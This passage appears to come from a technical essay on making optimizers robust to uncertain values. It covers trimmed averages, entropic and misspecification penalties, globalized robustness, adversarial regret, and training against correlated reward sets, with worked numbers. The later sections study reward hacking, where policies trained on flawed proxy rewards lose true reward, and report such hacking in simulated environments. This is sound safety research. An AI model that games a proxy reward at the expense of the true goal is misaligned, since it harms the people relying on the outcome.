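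Szabo and colleagues propose trimming by total weight instead. For each option, their rule discards the members that score it lowest, up to a chosen share of the credence, and the members that score it highest, up to the same share. It then averages the remaining scores. Trimming 10% at each end removes the deontological theory from the robot's decision and sends the robot to the closed room. The same rule picks A over B.

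Szabo and colleagues prove that the trimmed average is vulnerable to added theories exactly when their total credence exceeds the trimmed share. Taking the median, which amounts to trimming almost everything, removes the vulnerability. But if one theory has a credence above one half, the median depends on that theory alone, however high the stakes are according to the others. Szabo and colleagues suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

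The entropic formula fails their test because a member with any positive weight can determine the choice if its scores are low enough. If Z scored A at −1,000 instead of 0, the value of A at k = 20 would be about −908 and the rule would pick B. The ordinary average for A would still be 89, and trimming would remove the low score. Whether trimming is wise depends on why Z has so little weight. If people have examined Z and found good reasons to reject it, its low score for A does not justify giving up 40. If they have hardly considered Z, trimming may discard the only warning they have.

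### Where the weights come from

Maximin and unweighted regret require deciding which members to list, but not how to weight them. Averaging uses the weights directly as probabilities. In Armstrong's model, averaging tolerates moderate errors in the number of variables that matter, as long as every variable is on the list and in the right category.

Szabo and colleagues define credence as the extent to which a society supports a theory. The weights therefore measure popularity, so trimming may remove a minority's values because few people hold them, even if those people have thought carefully. A designer who wants to exclude only unreasonable members needs weights based on reasons or evidence.

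Under the entropic rule, the weights are a best guess, and k sets how far to trust them. A tenfold error in a member's weight moves the cap it places on an option by 2.3k, or 11.5 points at k = 5. Someone still has to choose k, and Strzalecki shows how to measure it from bets on two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and the other with an unknown mixture. Suppose a bet on red yields 100 points or nothing, and a person values it at 50 for the known urn but only 40 for the unknown one. If they consider red and black equally likely in the unknown urn, their k is about 122. This method is harder to apply to values, because no draw ever reveals which member was right, so a bet on one can't be settled.

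All these rules apply only to listed members. In the entropic rule, an unlisted member has zero weight, and Strzalecki's definition sets an infinite penalty for moving any weight to it. A lower k lets the adversary move weight more freely, but only among the listed members.

Adding the endorsed function to the set can help a great deal even if its weight is small. With the earlier budget of 40 and pollution as a side effect, the rule spends everything if the set contains only u1 and u2, and the endorsed value is −40. If the designer adds the endorsed function with a weight of 0.01, the rule spends about 21 at k = 5, and the endorsed value rises to about −1. But the designer must have thought of pollution to add that function at all. Penalties for leaving the set are based on distance from the listed members, so they don't require anyone to write down what lies beyond them.

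## Protecting against possibilities outside the set

A penalty for leaving the set requires a definition of distance from the set, and that definition determines which possibilities outside the set the penalty can cover. Economists have developed such penalties for people who use several models of the world and suspect that all of them are wrong.

### Structured and unstructured models

In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) consider a policy maker who must choose a climate policy using several climate models. A model here is a probability distribution over states of the world. Structured models are those the policy maker has a substantive reason to use, such as a scientific theory. All other distributions are unstructured models, used only to represent ways the structured models might be wrong.

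Maximin would value a policy by its lowest expected payoff under any structured model. The new criterion takes the minimum over all models and adds a charge for distance:

V(f) = min over all p of [ expected payoff of f under p + C(p, Q) ].

Here f is the policy, Q is the set of structured models, and C(p, Q) is the distance from p to the nearest of them. An imaginary adversary can choose any structured model without penalty but incurs a penalty for choosing an unstructured one. The penalty grows with distance, so a more distant model must lower the expected payoff by more for the adversary to choose it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe the unstructured models as a "protective belt".

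The most convenient distance is λ times relative entropy. With it, one can apply the entropic formula to each structured model, using λ in place of k, and take the lowest value without searching through the unstructured models. As with plain maximin, adding mixtures of the structured models does not change this minimum.

Two familiar rules are limiting cases of this criterion. If λ is infinite, the adversary must stay within Q, and the criterion becomes plain maximin over the structured models. Maximin therefore suits someone who doesn't know which model is right but isn't worried that they are all wrong. If Q contains only one model, the criterion becomes the multiplier preferences that the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed from control theory, for a decision maker who has a single model but doesn't fully trust it.

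Suppose a bet pays 10 or 0, and the chance of winning ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 across the structured models. The model with a chance of 0.4 always gives the lowest value, so the adversary starts from that model.

| λ | Chance of winning the adversary chooses | Expected payoff at that chance | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.40 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.97 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 2.12 |
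| 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.51 |

The difference between the last two columns is the adversary's penalty. Given a choice between the bet and a sure payment of 3, plain maximin picks the bet, while the criterion with λ = 10 picks the payment. Under a single model with a 0.5 chance of winning, the bet's expected payoff is 5, and multiplier preferences value it at 3.80 for λ = 10 and 2.83 for λ = 5.

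The discount grows with the stakes. At λ = 10, a bet that pays 1 or 0 is worth 3% less than under plain maximin, and a bet that pays 100 or 0 is worth 87% less. An optimizer that uses this criterion therefore becomes more cautious as it becomes able to produce larger differences in payoff, even if λ stays the same.

### The axioms behind the criterion

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from axioms about two rankings. The first, the dominance relation, contains only the comparisons that the decision maker could defend to others, so it can leave options unranked. The second, the behavioural ranking, determines what the decision maker chooses and therefore has to rank every option.

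Two axioms connect the rankings. Consistency requires choices to follow the dominance relation wherever it ranks two options. Caution requires the decision maker to take a sure outcome over an uncertain option unless the option dominates it. Caution produces the minimum over structured models. Without it, the decision maker could average over the structured models, as in the learning model that Lanzani studied. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret the weights in such an average as the probabilities that each model is the best available fit. The weights can't be the probabilities that each model is correct, because the decision maker suspects that none of them is. A designer who weights value functions but doubts that any of them is exactly right could interpret those weights in the same way.

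Two coherence axioms give the structured models their special status. Objective coherence says that two options are equally good if they lead to the same outcomes with certainty under every structured model. Subjective coherence says that the decision maker must choose a sure outcome over an option if the sure outcome is better than the option's expected payoff under even one structured model or mixture of structured models. Other distributions don't impose this requirement. For example, the decision maker must choose a sure payoff of 4.5 over the bet, because the bet's expected payoff is 4 under one structured model. But the decision maker need not choose a sure payoff of 1.5 over the bet, even though the bet's expected payoff is only 1 under an unstructured model with a 0.1 chance of winning.

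The remaining links concern changes to the set of structured models. If one option dominates another, it must still do so after the decision maker discards some of the models. If it dominates under each model separately, it must also dominate under the whole set. There is also a technical continuity condition.

The most contentious part of the theory is that it gives up the usual independence axiom. Under this axiom, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with the same third option. The bet is a counterexample. At λ = 10, a sure 3 is better than the bet, which is worth 2.91. Suppose a fair coin toss then replaces either choice with zero half the time. The sure payment becomes worth 1.5, while the bet becomes a bet on 5 or 0, worth 1.71, so the preference reverses.

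Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that ruling out such reversals, even only for mixtures with sure outcomes, leaves only plain maximin. They instead require only that replacing the sure outcome in the mixture with another, in the same proportion, never reverses a preference. Anyone who wants protection from wrong models within this theory therefore has to accept that their choices depend on scale.

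The axioms and some standard conditions hold exactly when a single utility function and a single distance represent both rankings for every set of structured models. They don't determine which distance to use or how large λ should be. If the distance is the Gini index instead of relative entropy, for example, the earlier variance shortcut becomes the exact rule, as long as the payoffs don't vary too much. The bet is then worth 2.8 for λ = 10.

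### Treating the value function as part of the state

The theory deals with uncertainty about the state of the world and assumes one fixed utility function. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues remark that a modest reframing would allow the utility function to include unknown parameters. To apply this to uncertain values, each state's description would specify which value function is correct. An option's payoff in a state is then its score under that state's value function, and a structured model is a set of weights on the possible value functions.

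In the budget problem with B = 10, spending everything on a scores 15 if u1 is correct and 5 if u2 is, which is the same as the bet plus a sure 5. If the structured models give u1 a weight from 0.4 to 0.6, this plan is worth 9 under plain maximin and 7.91 under the criterion with λ = 10. The even split scores 10 under both functions, so it is worth 10 at every λ.

To gain any protection against possibilities outside the admissible set, the designer has to use models that spread their weight over several functions. The obvious translation, which turns each member of the set into a model that is certain of that member, adds none. A model that is certain of u1 gives everything else zero probability, so relative entropy puts an infinite penalty on every departure from it. The criterion then becomes plain maximin over the members at every λ.

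### What the belt cannot reach

The same problem affects any possibility that all the structured models leave out. Suppose the bookmaker may be a fraud, in which case the bettor loses 1,000. If every structured model gives fraud zero probability, relative entropy puts an infinite penalty on any model that gives it a positive probability. The bet's value therefore stays at 2.91 when λ = 10, and no λ, however small, makes it negative.

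Choosing another distance that satisfies the axioms won't help. Under every structured model, the bet is certain to have the same outcome as an otherwise identical bet with a bookmaker who is certainly honest, so objective coherence requires the decision maker to rank the two equally. Every distance that the theorem allows must therefore assign fraud an infinite penalty.

If even one structured model gives fraud a one-in-a-million chance, the value of the bet at λ = 10 falls from 2.91 to about −862. With a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, it falls only to 2.62. The belt can therefore make an enormous allowance for a remote disaster, but it makes none for a disaster that every structured model rules out.

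This is a serious limitation when the uncertainty is about values. With a budget of 40, the even split scores 40 under both u1 and u2, so there is no variation for the criterion to discount. It assigns the plan a value of 40 however small λ is, even though pollution makes the endorsed value −40.

One response is to require every model to give every possibility a positive probability. Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026) explicitly assume this in *Complexity and Misspecification*, where the list of outcomes is finite. If their decision maker's fear of misspecification becomes extreme, the decision maker considers every distribution over those outcomes and values each action under the distribution that is worst for it. The requirement prevents models from giving listed outcomes zero probability, but it doesn't add any missing outcomes to the list.

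Fudenberg and Mudekereza also point out that relative entropy doesn't measure how complicated the adversary's scenario is. They add a term that makes the adversary prefer scenarios that concentrate probability on a few outcomes. In a choice between a safe and a risky action, a strong enough term ends the kind of cycling that Lanzani found. The adversary still can't use an outcome that isn't on the list.

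### Distances that cover zero-probability events

A designer can avoid the infinite penalty by giving up objective coherence. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that their theorem then allows any statistical distance, including ones that stay finite when a model adds a new possibility. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) studies decisions based on predictions of unknown reliability and includes two suitable distances.

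The first is relative entropy with its arguments reversed. It measures how far the original model is from the alternative, so it is infinite if the alternative rules out something the original allows, but finite if the alternative only adds possibilities. Suppose the adversary takes the model with a 0.4 chance of winning, gives fraud a probability of 1%, and scales down the other probabilities. The reversed relative entropy is −log(0.99), so the penalty at λ = 10 is only about 0.1, but the expected payoff falls from 4 to −6.04.

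This distance has the opposite weakness. The penalty depends on how much probability the adversary moves, but not on which outcomes receive it, so the value of the bet depends heavily on the worst outcome in the description. Adding a worse outcome can always lower the value further. When the uncertainty is about values, the same problem arises as with u3, the implausible function that stopped all spending.

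The other is the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the amount of probability moved by how far it moves. Suppose the distance between two outcomes of the bet is the difference in their payoffs. Moving a probability of 0.001 from a payoff of 0 to a loss of 1,000 then uses 1 unit of the adversary's allowance and lowers the expected payoff by 1. With an allowance of 1, the adversary can reduce the bet's expected payoff from 4 to 3, and with an allowance of 5 it can reduce it to −1. A worse outcome gives the adversary no advantage, because it is proportionally further away. This protection disappears if harm grows faster than distance.

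Both distances cover only possibilities that are in the description of the state. Every model can give fraud zero probability, but someone must have included fraud as something that can happen and, for the Wasserstein distance, decided how far it is from other possibilities. A designer who uses either distance for values would need a space of value functions with a dimension for pollution, even if every posited model sets the harm from pollution to zero. This is easier than knowing how much people mind pollution, but the designer still has to think of pollution.

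### Allowing performance to decline gradually

Engineers can specify more directly how a decision should perform outside the set. Ordinary robust optimization guarantees a certain level of performance for every case in the set but none for cases outside it, so performance can be as bad just outside the set as far from it. In *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006) added the requirement of a "controlled deterioration in performance" outside the set. This approach is now known as globalized robustness.

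The designer specifies two sets. *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework* (2020) describes the inner set as the "normal range" and the outer set as everything "physically possible". A decision must meet the full requirement in the inner set. Elsewhere in the outer set it can fall short, but the distance from the inner set limits the shortfall, as Ben-Tal, Brekelmans and colleagues explain in *Globalized robust optimization for nonlinear uncertain inequalities*. *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019) calls the rate at which the allowed shortfall grows with distance a global sensitivity parameter, α. When the probability distribution is uncertain, the distance can be an average. In *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples*, Li and Xing (2022) control how cautious the decision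 is through the expected distance of the uncertain quantities from a core set based on data.

For an admissible value set, the requirement is that the chosen option x should satisfy

w(x) ≥ v − α × (distance from w to the set)

for every value function w in the outer set, where v is the score that x has to reach inside the set.

The penalty criterion gives a guarantee of the same kind. Since V(f) is the minimum of the expected payoff plus the charge, the expected payoff under any model p is at least V(f) − C(p, Q). At λ = 10, for example, the bet's expected payoff is at least 2.91 minus the charge for the true chance of winning. If that chance is 0.2, the charge is 0.92 and the guarantee is 2.00, which is almost exactly the true expected payoff. If the charge is infinite, the lower bound is minus infinity, so it guarantees nothing.

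In the budget problem, let people's values be s − cs², where s is total spending and c is the strength of the side effect. In the set, c is zero, so c also measures the distance from the set. A plan that spends s loses s² for each unit of c, which gives a sensitivity of 1,600 for spending 40 and 100 for spending 10. If the designer limits sensitivity to α = 100, the optimizer spends 10 and leaves 30 unspent. If the true strength is 0.05, the endorsed value is then 5, the best attainable. With α = 400, the optimizer spends 20 and the endorsed value is zero.

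The designer here needed no probability for the side effect and no estimate of its strength, but had to know that harm might grow with the square of spending and then choose α. Kurtz and van Parys show that choosing a rate of decline can differ less from ordinary robustness than it appears to. They analyse a related method, robust satisficing, in which the designer sets a target for performance when the prediction is correct, then makes performance decline as slowly as possible as the true value moves away from the prediction. Under convexity conditions, some solution to this problem is also an ordinary robust solution for a set of some size. In the budget problem, a target of 10 leads to spending 10, which is also the worst-case choice if c can be anything up to 0.05. By setting a target, the designer still chooses the size of a set, though the target may be easier to justify.

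### Adversarial regret

Choosing the size of the set is hardest when a prediction has no useful error bound. Kurtz and van Parys call a prediction "wild" if it is usually accurate but the only provable limit on its error is far larger than the typical error. They give neural networks as an example, so a value function that a network learns from people's feedback would usually be a wild prediction. A set so large that it must contain the truth would make the robust guarantee worthless, while a smaller set gives no guarantee if the truth lies outside it.

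Their solution is to perform reasonably well for every size of set at once. For a choice x and a possible error γ, they define adversarial regret as

A(x, γ) = (worst cost of x within distance γ of the prediction) − (lowest worst cost that any choice achieves within γ).

Adversarial regret compares a choice with that of a decision maker who knows how large the prediction error may be (γ) but not its direction. GARO picks the choice that keeps this regret within the smallest possible multiple of an allowance for every γ. The allowance can be constant, grow with γ, or be proportional to that decision maker's cost.

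Ordinary minimax regret also counts favourable cases, and it trades protection against bad cases for gains in good ones. Adversarial regret compares only worst cases, so it is never larger than the ordinary maximum regret.

Kurtz and van Parys illustrate the difference with a company that has to choose a site to serve customers spread over a region. A customer's frustration is the square of the distance to the site. The company predicts where the customers will be, and γ is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and the true distribution.

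If the company trusts the prediction, the best site is the average predicted location, but the adversarial regret of this site rises quickly as γ grows. The robust site starts at the same place and moves toward the centre of the region as the company guards against larger errors. In the paper's example, it reaches the centre by γ = 0.25 and stays there for all larger errors, so the prediction no longer affects the company's choice.

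In the example, the site that minimizes ordinary regret has a higher adversarial regret than the unprotected site at every γ, including zero, where the prediction is exactly right. A site's ordinary regret under a distribution is its squared distance from that distribution's average location, so minimax regret puts the site in the middle of all the averages the customers could have, including averages that would make the problem easy. With the same allowance for every γ, GARO picks a site that neither of the other methods would pick for any size of set. That site's adversarial regret is at most about 0.046 whatever the error, and no other site has a lower maximum.

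The budget problem shows how the rules compare when applied to values, with scores in place of costs. The budget is 40, and the designer considers side-effect strengths from zero up to a limit. The true strength is still 0.05.

| Rule | Total spent, limit 0.1 | Endorsed value | Total spent, limit 1 | Endorsed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no side effect | 40 | −40 | 40 | −40 |
| Worst case over the whole range | 5 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
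| GARO, equal allowance | 19.4 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| GARO, proportional allowance | 9.4 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

With the lower limit, the proportional rule comes very close to the best attainable value of 5. It guarantees at least 23% of what the benchmark could guarantee, whatever the strength of the side effect. When the limit is ten times higher, this share falls to 2.5%, and the rule with an equal allowance does much better. GARO is less sensitive to the limit than the worst-case rule, but the designer must still choose the limit and the allowance without knowing the side effect's true strength.

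Minimax regret gives the same spending as the equal-allowance rule as long as c can't be negative. Suppose the designer also doesn't know the direction of the error, as in Armstrong's mirror-image problem, and lets c range from −0.1 to 0.1. If c is negative, more spending is far better than the set implies, so total spending under minimax regret rises to 31.4 to avoid missing that gain. The endorsed value is then about −18. Under GARO with an equal allowance, total spending is still 19.4.

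### Experiments with unreliable predictions

Kurtz and van Parys tested these methods on a purchasing problem with 50 items. The aim is to buy items that together meet a requirement at the lowest cost, when the costs are uncertain. They combined five versions of the problem with five artificial data sets of 5,000 observations each, and used 80% of the data to make the decisions and the rest to test them.

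They first examined ordinary robust optimization on data from a normal distribution, guarding against all costs within an ellipsoid around the average. The ellipsoids that gave good results on new data were at most about 12% of the size needed to contain 99% of the training data. No training or test observations were inside them, so the formal guarantees didn't apply to any case in the data, even though the robust solutions worked well. One reason is that with 50 uncertain costs, the errors add up and almost every observation is far from the average in at least some respects.

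A set can improve decisions by discouraging extreme choices even when the truth is outside it, so whether it contains the truth is not the only measure of its value. But a designer who tunes its size until the decisions look good can't then rely on the set's guarantee.

In the main comparison, GARO's allowance was (1 + γ)^q, with q between 0 and 2. The results depended on the data.

| Data | Performance of GARO on new data |
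|---|---|
| Normal distribution | With q of at least 0.5, a better balance of average and worst cost than the other methods, though robust satisficing came close with a suitable target |
| Normal distribution, where expensive items have less variable costs | Worst costs near the best of any method; with q of at least 1, a lower average cost than trusting the prediction |
| Heavy-tailed distribution, with a few extremely high costs | With q of at least 1, nearly the best average cost, but a higher worst cost than most other methods; with q = 0, nearly the best worst cost |

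On the normally distributed data, GARO also gave much tighter guarantees than the alternatives over the range where the test observations lay, for nearly all values of q. Ordinary minimax regret either gave the same solution as trusting the prediction or did very badly. GARO took about six seconds per problem, and the other methods took about one second or less.

The heavy-tailed results matter most for an optimizer that could cause a rare disaster. In the heavy-tailed cases, the choice of q decided whether GARO was among the best or among the worst. A large q allows much more regret when the prediction is far off, which is when those disasters occur. The experiments used costs that add up across items, with every item known in advance, so they tested errors in the weights on known features but not the omission of a feature.

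### Omitted harms and omitted goods

Pollution makes the chosen plan worse than the set predicts, so a rule based on low scores can detect it once the description includes pollution. A missing good is harder to protect. Suppose a unit spent on a or b is worth 1, and a unit kept in reserve is worth some unknown amount between 0 and 2. With a budget of 10, a plan that keeps r units in reserve has its lowest score, 10 − r, when the reserve is worthless. The worst-case rule therefore selects r = 0. GARO does too, because that choice is best in the worst case for every γ.

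Under minimax regret, the best choice is to keep half the budget. If the reserve is worthless, keeping r units loses r compared with spending everything. If each unit is worth 2, it loses 10 − r compared with keeping everything. The larger of these losses is smallest at r = 5. Minimax regret favours a reserve here because it takes favourable cases into account, which is also why its recommendation on pollution was reckless.

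Changing the baseline also changes the worst-case choice here. If leaving the whole budget unspent scores zero under every value function, the worst-case choice is to spend nothing, because each unit might be worth 2 in reserve. With this baseline, GARO with an equal allowance gives a reserve of 5 units, the same as minimax regret.

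## Training against a set of reward functions

Learning systems usually start with one proxy reward and a reference policy that people already trust, rather than a list of value functions, so a designer who wants an admissible value set has to build it from those two things. Later work builds on a definition from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if the two have a correlation coefficient of r, above zero, over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

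### A set built from correlation

Liu and colleagues train a policy against every reward function that fits this description. A policy's occupancy is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that it spends in each combination of situation and action. Let p be the proxy, shifted and rescaled so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy's occupancy. The set contains every reward function R that satisfies three conditions under that same occupancy:

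mean of R = M

standard deviation of R = V

correlation of R with p = r.

M and V are the same for every member and don't affect which policy is best, so Liu and colleagues set them to 0 and 1. This normalization settles the baseline problem that maximin has with values, because every member gives the reference policy the same score. Maximin then compares improvements on that policy, measured in standard deviations. The normalization is still a substantive choice, because it stretches a reward that hardly varies under the reference policy to the same spread as one that varies a lot.

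Membership depends on how a reward function behaves, not on which features it includes, so the set can contain values nobody has thought of. Suppose the reference policy in the budget problem splits its spending evenly between a and b, and spends every total s between 0 and 1 equally often. The endorsed value with pollution, s − 0.05s², then has a correlation of 0.9999 with s, so it belongs to the set for that r even though the designer has never heard of pollution.

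### The worst reward in the set

Liu and colleagues find the worst reward function in the set for a new policy by first expressing that policy's average reward in terms of the reference policy. Let L be the new policy's occupancy of a situation and action divided by the reference policy's. The new policy's average reward under a reward function R is then the average of L × R under the reference policy. The worst reward function is the R that makes this average as low as possible while meeting the three conditions.

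They attach a Lagrange multiplier to each condition: λ1 for the correlation, λ2 for the mean and λ3 for the variance. For fixed multipliers the problem is quadratic in R at each situation and action, and setting the derivative to zero gives

R* = (L − λ1 p − λ2) / (2 λ3).

Since λ3 is negative, R* is lowest where L is highest, apart from the correction for the proxy. The worst reward therefore penalizes whatever the new policy does much more often than the reference policy did. Substituting R* into the three conditions determines the multipliers.

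The usual duality theorems don't cover this case, because fixing the variance turns the set into the surface of a sphere, which isn't convex. Liu and colleagues show that the solution is optimal anyway, since a linear function on a sphere has one minimum, one maximum and no other stationary points.

The sphere also gives a shorter route to the answer. With M = 0 and V = 1, each member is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times some function that has unit variance and no correlation with the proxy. The adversary can choose only the second function, and it does the most damage by pointing that function against the policy's departure from the reference. The new policy's guaranteed improvement is therefore

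r P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

P is the new policy's average proxy reward, and r P is the part of it that must carry over to the true reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy, so it is zero if the policies behave identically and grows as they diverge. Subtracting P² leaves the part of this divergence that the higher proxy reward doesn't account for. P² never exceeds χ², so the square root is always defined. The factor √(1 − r²) is how much of a member's variation the proxy doesn't determine.

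Take a policy with P = 2 and χ² = 9. The second square root is √5, or about 2.24.

| Correlation r | Carried over from the proxy | Penalty | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 2.05 | −1.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

The guarantee is positive only when r² is above 1 − P²/χ², which here requires r to be above 0.745. If P is positive, the guarantee rises with r, so a designer who underestimates the correlation still gets a valid but weaker bound.

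All these figures depend on the theorem's two assumptions, that the true reward is in the set and that the new policy does only what the reference policy sometimes does. In the budget problem, a policy that always spends between 0.9 and 1 has χ² = 9 and P = 1.56. At r = 0.9999 its guaranteed improvement is 1.52 standard deviations, and its actual improvement by the endorsed values is 1.54. A policy that spends more than 1 has no guarantee. The optimizer therefore avoids the ruinous total of 40 without anyone having described the harm, but it also misses the best total, 10, and achieves a value of at most 0.95 when 5 was attainable.

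### Results in five environments

The main rival in the experiments is the method that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). ORPO maximizes

average proxy reward − λ √χ², with λ = σ √(1 − r²),

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. In Laidlaw and colleagues' own tests, policies trained with no penalty hacked the reward in every environment. A penalty based on χ² did about as well as, or better than, one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the usual choice in language-model training.

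Liu and colleagues' method, Max-Min, differs from ORPO in two ways. It doesn't penalize the part of the departure that the proxy accounts for, and it weights its penalty by √(1 − r²)/r relative to the proxy reward. That weight is 0.48 at r = 0.9 and 9.9 at r = 0.1, whereas ORPO's λ never exceeds σ.

The proxy reward is flawed in a different way in each of the five environments. In Traffic, self-driving cars merge onto a highway, and the proxy rewards speed while the true reward is based on commuting time. In Pandemic, a government sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost. In Glucose, a controller gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and the proxy measures the cost of treatment instead of the health risk. In Tomato, an agent waters plants on a small grid, and the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. In the last environment, a language model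 answers prompts. The proxy is a 70-million-parameter reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer), and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stands in for the true reward.

All training used only the proxy. Liu and colleagues also ran ORPO with a better-trained discriminator, the network that estimates L by learning to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. In the original ORPO code, the discriminator's loss in Traffic stayed at about 1.4, the same as guessing. With more training, it fell below 0.2.

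The table gives the true reward in each environment's own units.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 |

Max-Min improved on the reference policy in every environment. ORPO hacked the reward in Pandemic, where its proxy reward rose by 1.4 and its true reward fell by 0.8. But ORPO earned more true reward than Max-Min in the other three environments apart from Glucose. The comparison somewhat favours ORPO because it was tuned using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

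Max-Min's clearest advantage is in the worst case over the set, in standard deviations.

| Environment | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

These are large differences, but every figure in the table is negative. The reference policy's worst case is zero, since every member of the set gives it a mean reward of zero, so it scores higher than every trained policy on the objective that Max-Min maximizes. In Pandemic, a worst case of −63 at r = 0.7 corresponds to a χ² of about 8,000. With the proxy reward that Max-Min earned there, the worst case would have been zero or higher only if χ² were about 3 or less. The language model's worst case was close to zero. True reward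 did improve, but the theorem doesn't explain the improvements.

Averaging over the set reverses the ranking. For Traffic and Pandemic, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 weightings of the true reward's features at each of several correlation levels. The reference policy had the lowest average reward at every level, while Max-Min had the highest average and the smallest spread over a wide range of levels.

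The worst-case figures also exclude trajectories in situations that the reference policy never visited, though Liu and colleagues report how much time each policy spends in them. In Tomato, Max-Min spends about 1 part in 100,000 of its time there, and ORPO with the better discriminator spends about 3 parts. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that Max-Min is more robust. On their figures, though, Max-Min has the better overall worst case only if rewards in those situations can be lower than about −13,500 standard deviations. They found no policy entering such situations in Pandemic or Glucose, but they warn that the discriminator may have missed some.

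### A set with the wrong features

Since a set this broad includes some very strange rewards, Liu and colleagues also tried a narrower one. Linear Max-Min assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown, non-negative weights, so the adversary chooses only the weights. The known features are those in the proxy, which makes the assumption false in both environments where Liu and colleagues tested it. In Traffic, the proxy uses speed where the true reward uses commuting time, and in Pandemic, the proxy omits the political cost that the true reward includes.

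They computed each policy's worst case over weightings of the proxy's features, and again over weightings of the true reward's features.

| Policy | Traffic, proxy's features | Traffic, true features | Pandemic, proxy's features | Pandemic, true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −0.44 | −0.45 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| Max-Min | −0.06 | −0.06 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
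| Linear Max-Min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

Linear Max-Min is the only method with a positive guarantee, and only if its feature list is right. With the true features, its guarantee turns negative in both environments. In Traffic it falls below the guarantee of Max-Min, which doesn't assume a feature list and whose figures stay the same to two decimal places. In Pandemic it remains well above Max-Min's.

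The adversary's weights show why. In Traffic, the worst weighting for Max-Min puts nearly all the weight on headway, the distance between vehicles, which is on both lists. For Linear Max-Min, the largest weight goes to commuting time, the feature missing from its training. In Pandemic, the Max-Min policy incurs no political cost, so the adversary gains nothing by giving that cost any weight. The Linear Max-Min policy does incur it, and the adversary gives it by far the largest weight. A designer can use such weights as a quick version of the audit for binding members, to find which feature of a policy most needs checking. The weights can't reveal a problem with a feature that is on neither list.

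In Pandemic, Linear Max-Min raised the raw proxy score by 6.1 points, but the political cost, which its set omitted, reduced that gain by 4.0. Its true reward was still 2.1 points above the reference, twice Max-Min's gain and the highest of any policy. In Traffic it scored −675, better than Max-Min and close to ORPO. A set that is wrong about one feature can lose its guarantee and still produce a better outcome than a broader set, if the features it does have matter enough. Nobody could have predicted this from the proxy alone, and a larger political cost would have reversed the result.

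### Choosing the correlation

The results depend heavily on r, and no one has a principled way to choose it. Liu and colleagues trained a policy at each value from 0.1 to 0.9 and say they kept the one with the best worst-case result. The selected values of r were 0.3 for Traffic, 0.7 for Pandemic, 0.9 for Glucose, and 0.4 for both Tomato and the language model.

One weakness of this rule is that it judges each policy against a different set of reward functions. A higher r makes the set smaller, which improves the worst case for any policy with a positive proxy reward, whether or not the proxy deserves more trust.

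The choice of r matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues report all nine settings for every environment except the language model, and in 23 of these 36 results the Max-Min policy earned less true reward than the reference policy. It beat the reference only at r = 0.3 and 0.4 in Traffic, and only from 0.7 upwards in Pandemic and Glucose. At low r, training seems to have failed to find the cautious policy that would best satisfy the objective. Too much caution probably doesn't explain these failures, because a perfectly cautious policy would copy the reference policy and match its score, but at r = 0.1 the Traffic policy scored −1,428 against the reference's −1,004.

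The settings with the best worst case nevertheless beat the reference policy in Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose. Tomato is an exception because its reported setting doesn't have the best worst case.

| r in training, Tomato | Worst case | True reward (reference 5.96) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.34 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | −0.72 | 7.79 |
| 0.4 | −1.37 | 8.24 |
| 0.7 | −1.33 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | −5.49 | 0.37 |

The rule would have selected 0.2, which has a slightly lower true reward than 0.4, the best of the nine settings. But the policies trained at 0.1 and 0.7 watered almost nothing, and their worst cases are slightly better than that of the best policy. A designer who saw only the worst cases could not have distinguished these two policies from the best one.

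Liu and colleagues suggest two better approaches. If people can supply the true reward for a sample of situations, the designer can estimate r directly and use the lower end of its confidence interval. Suppose 100 independent samples give a correlation of 0.70. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.79, and at 0.58 the policy with P = 2 and χ² = 9 has a guaranteed improvement of about −0.65. The samples have to come from the reference policy, so the designer can use them to judge how far to trust the proxy only under that policy.

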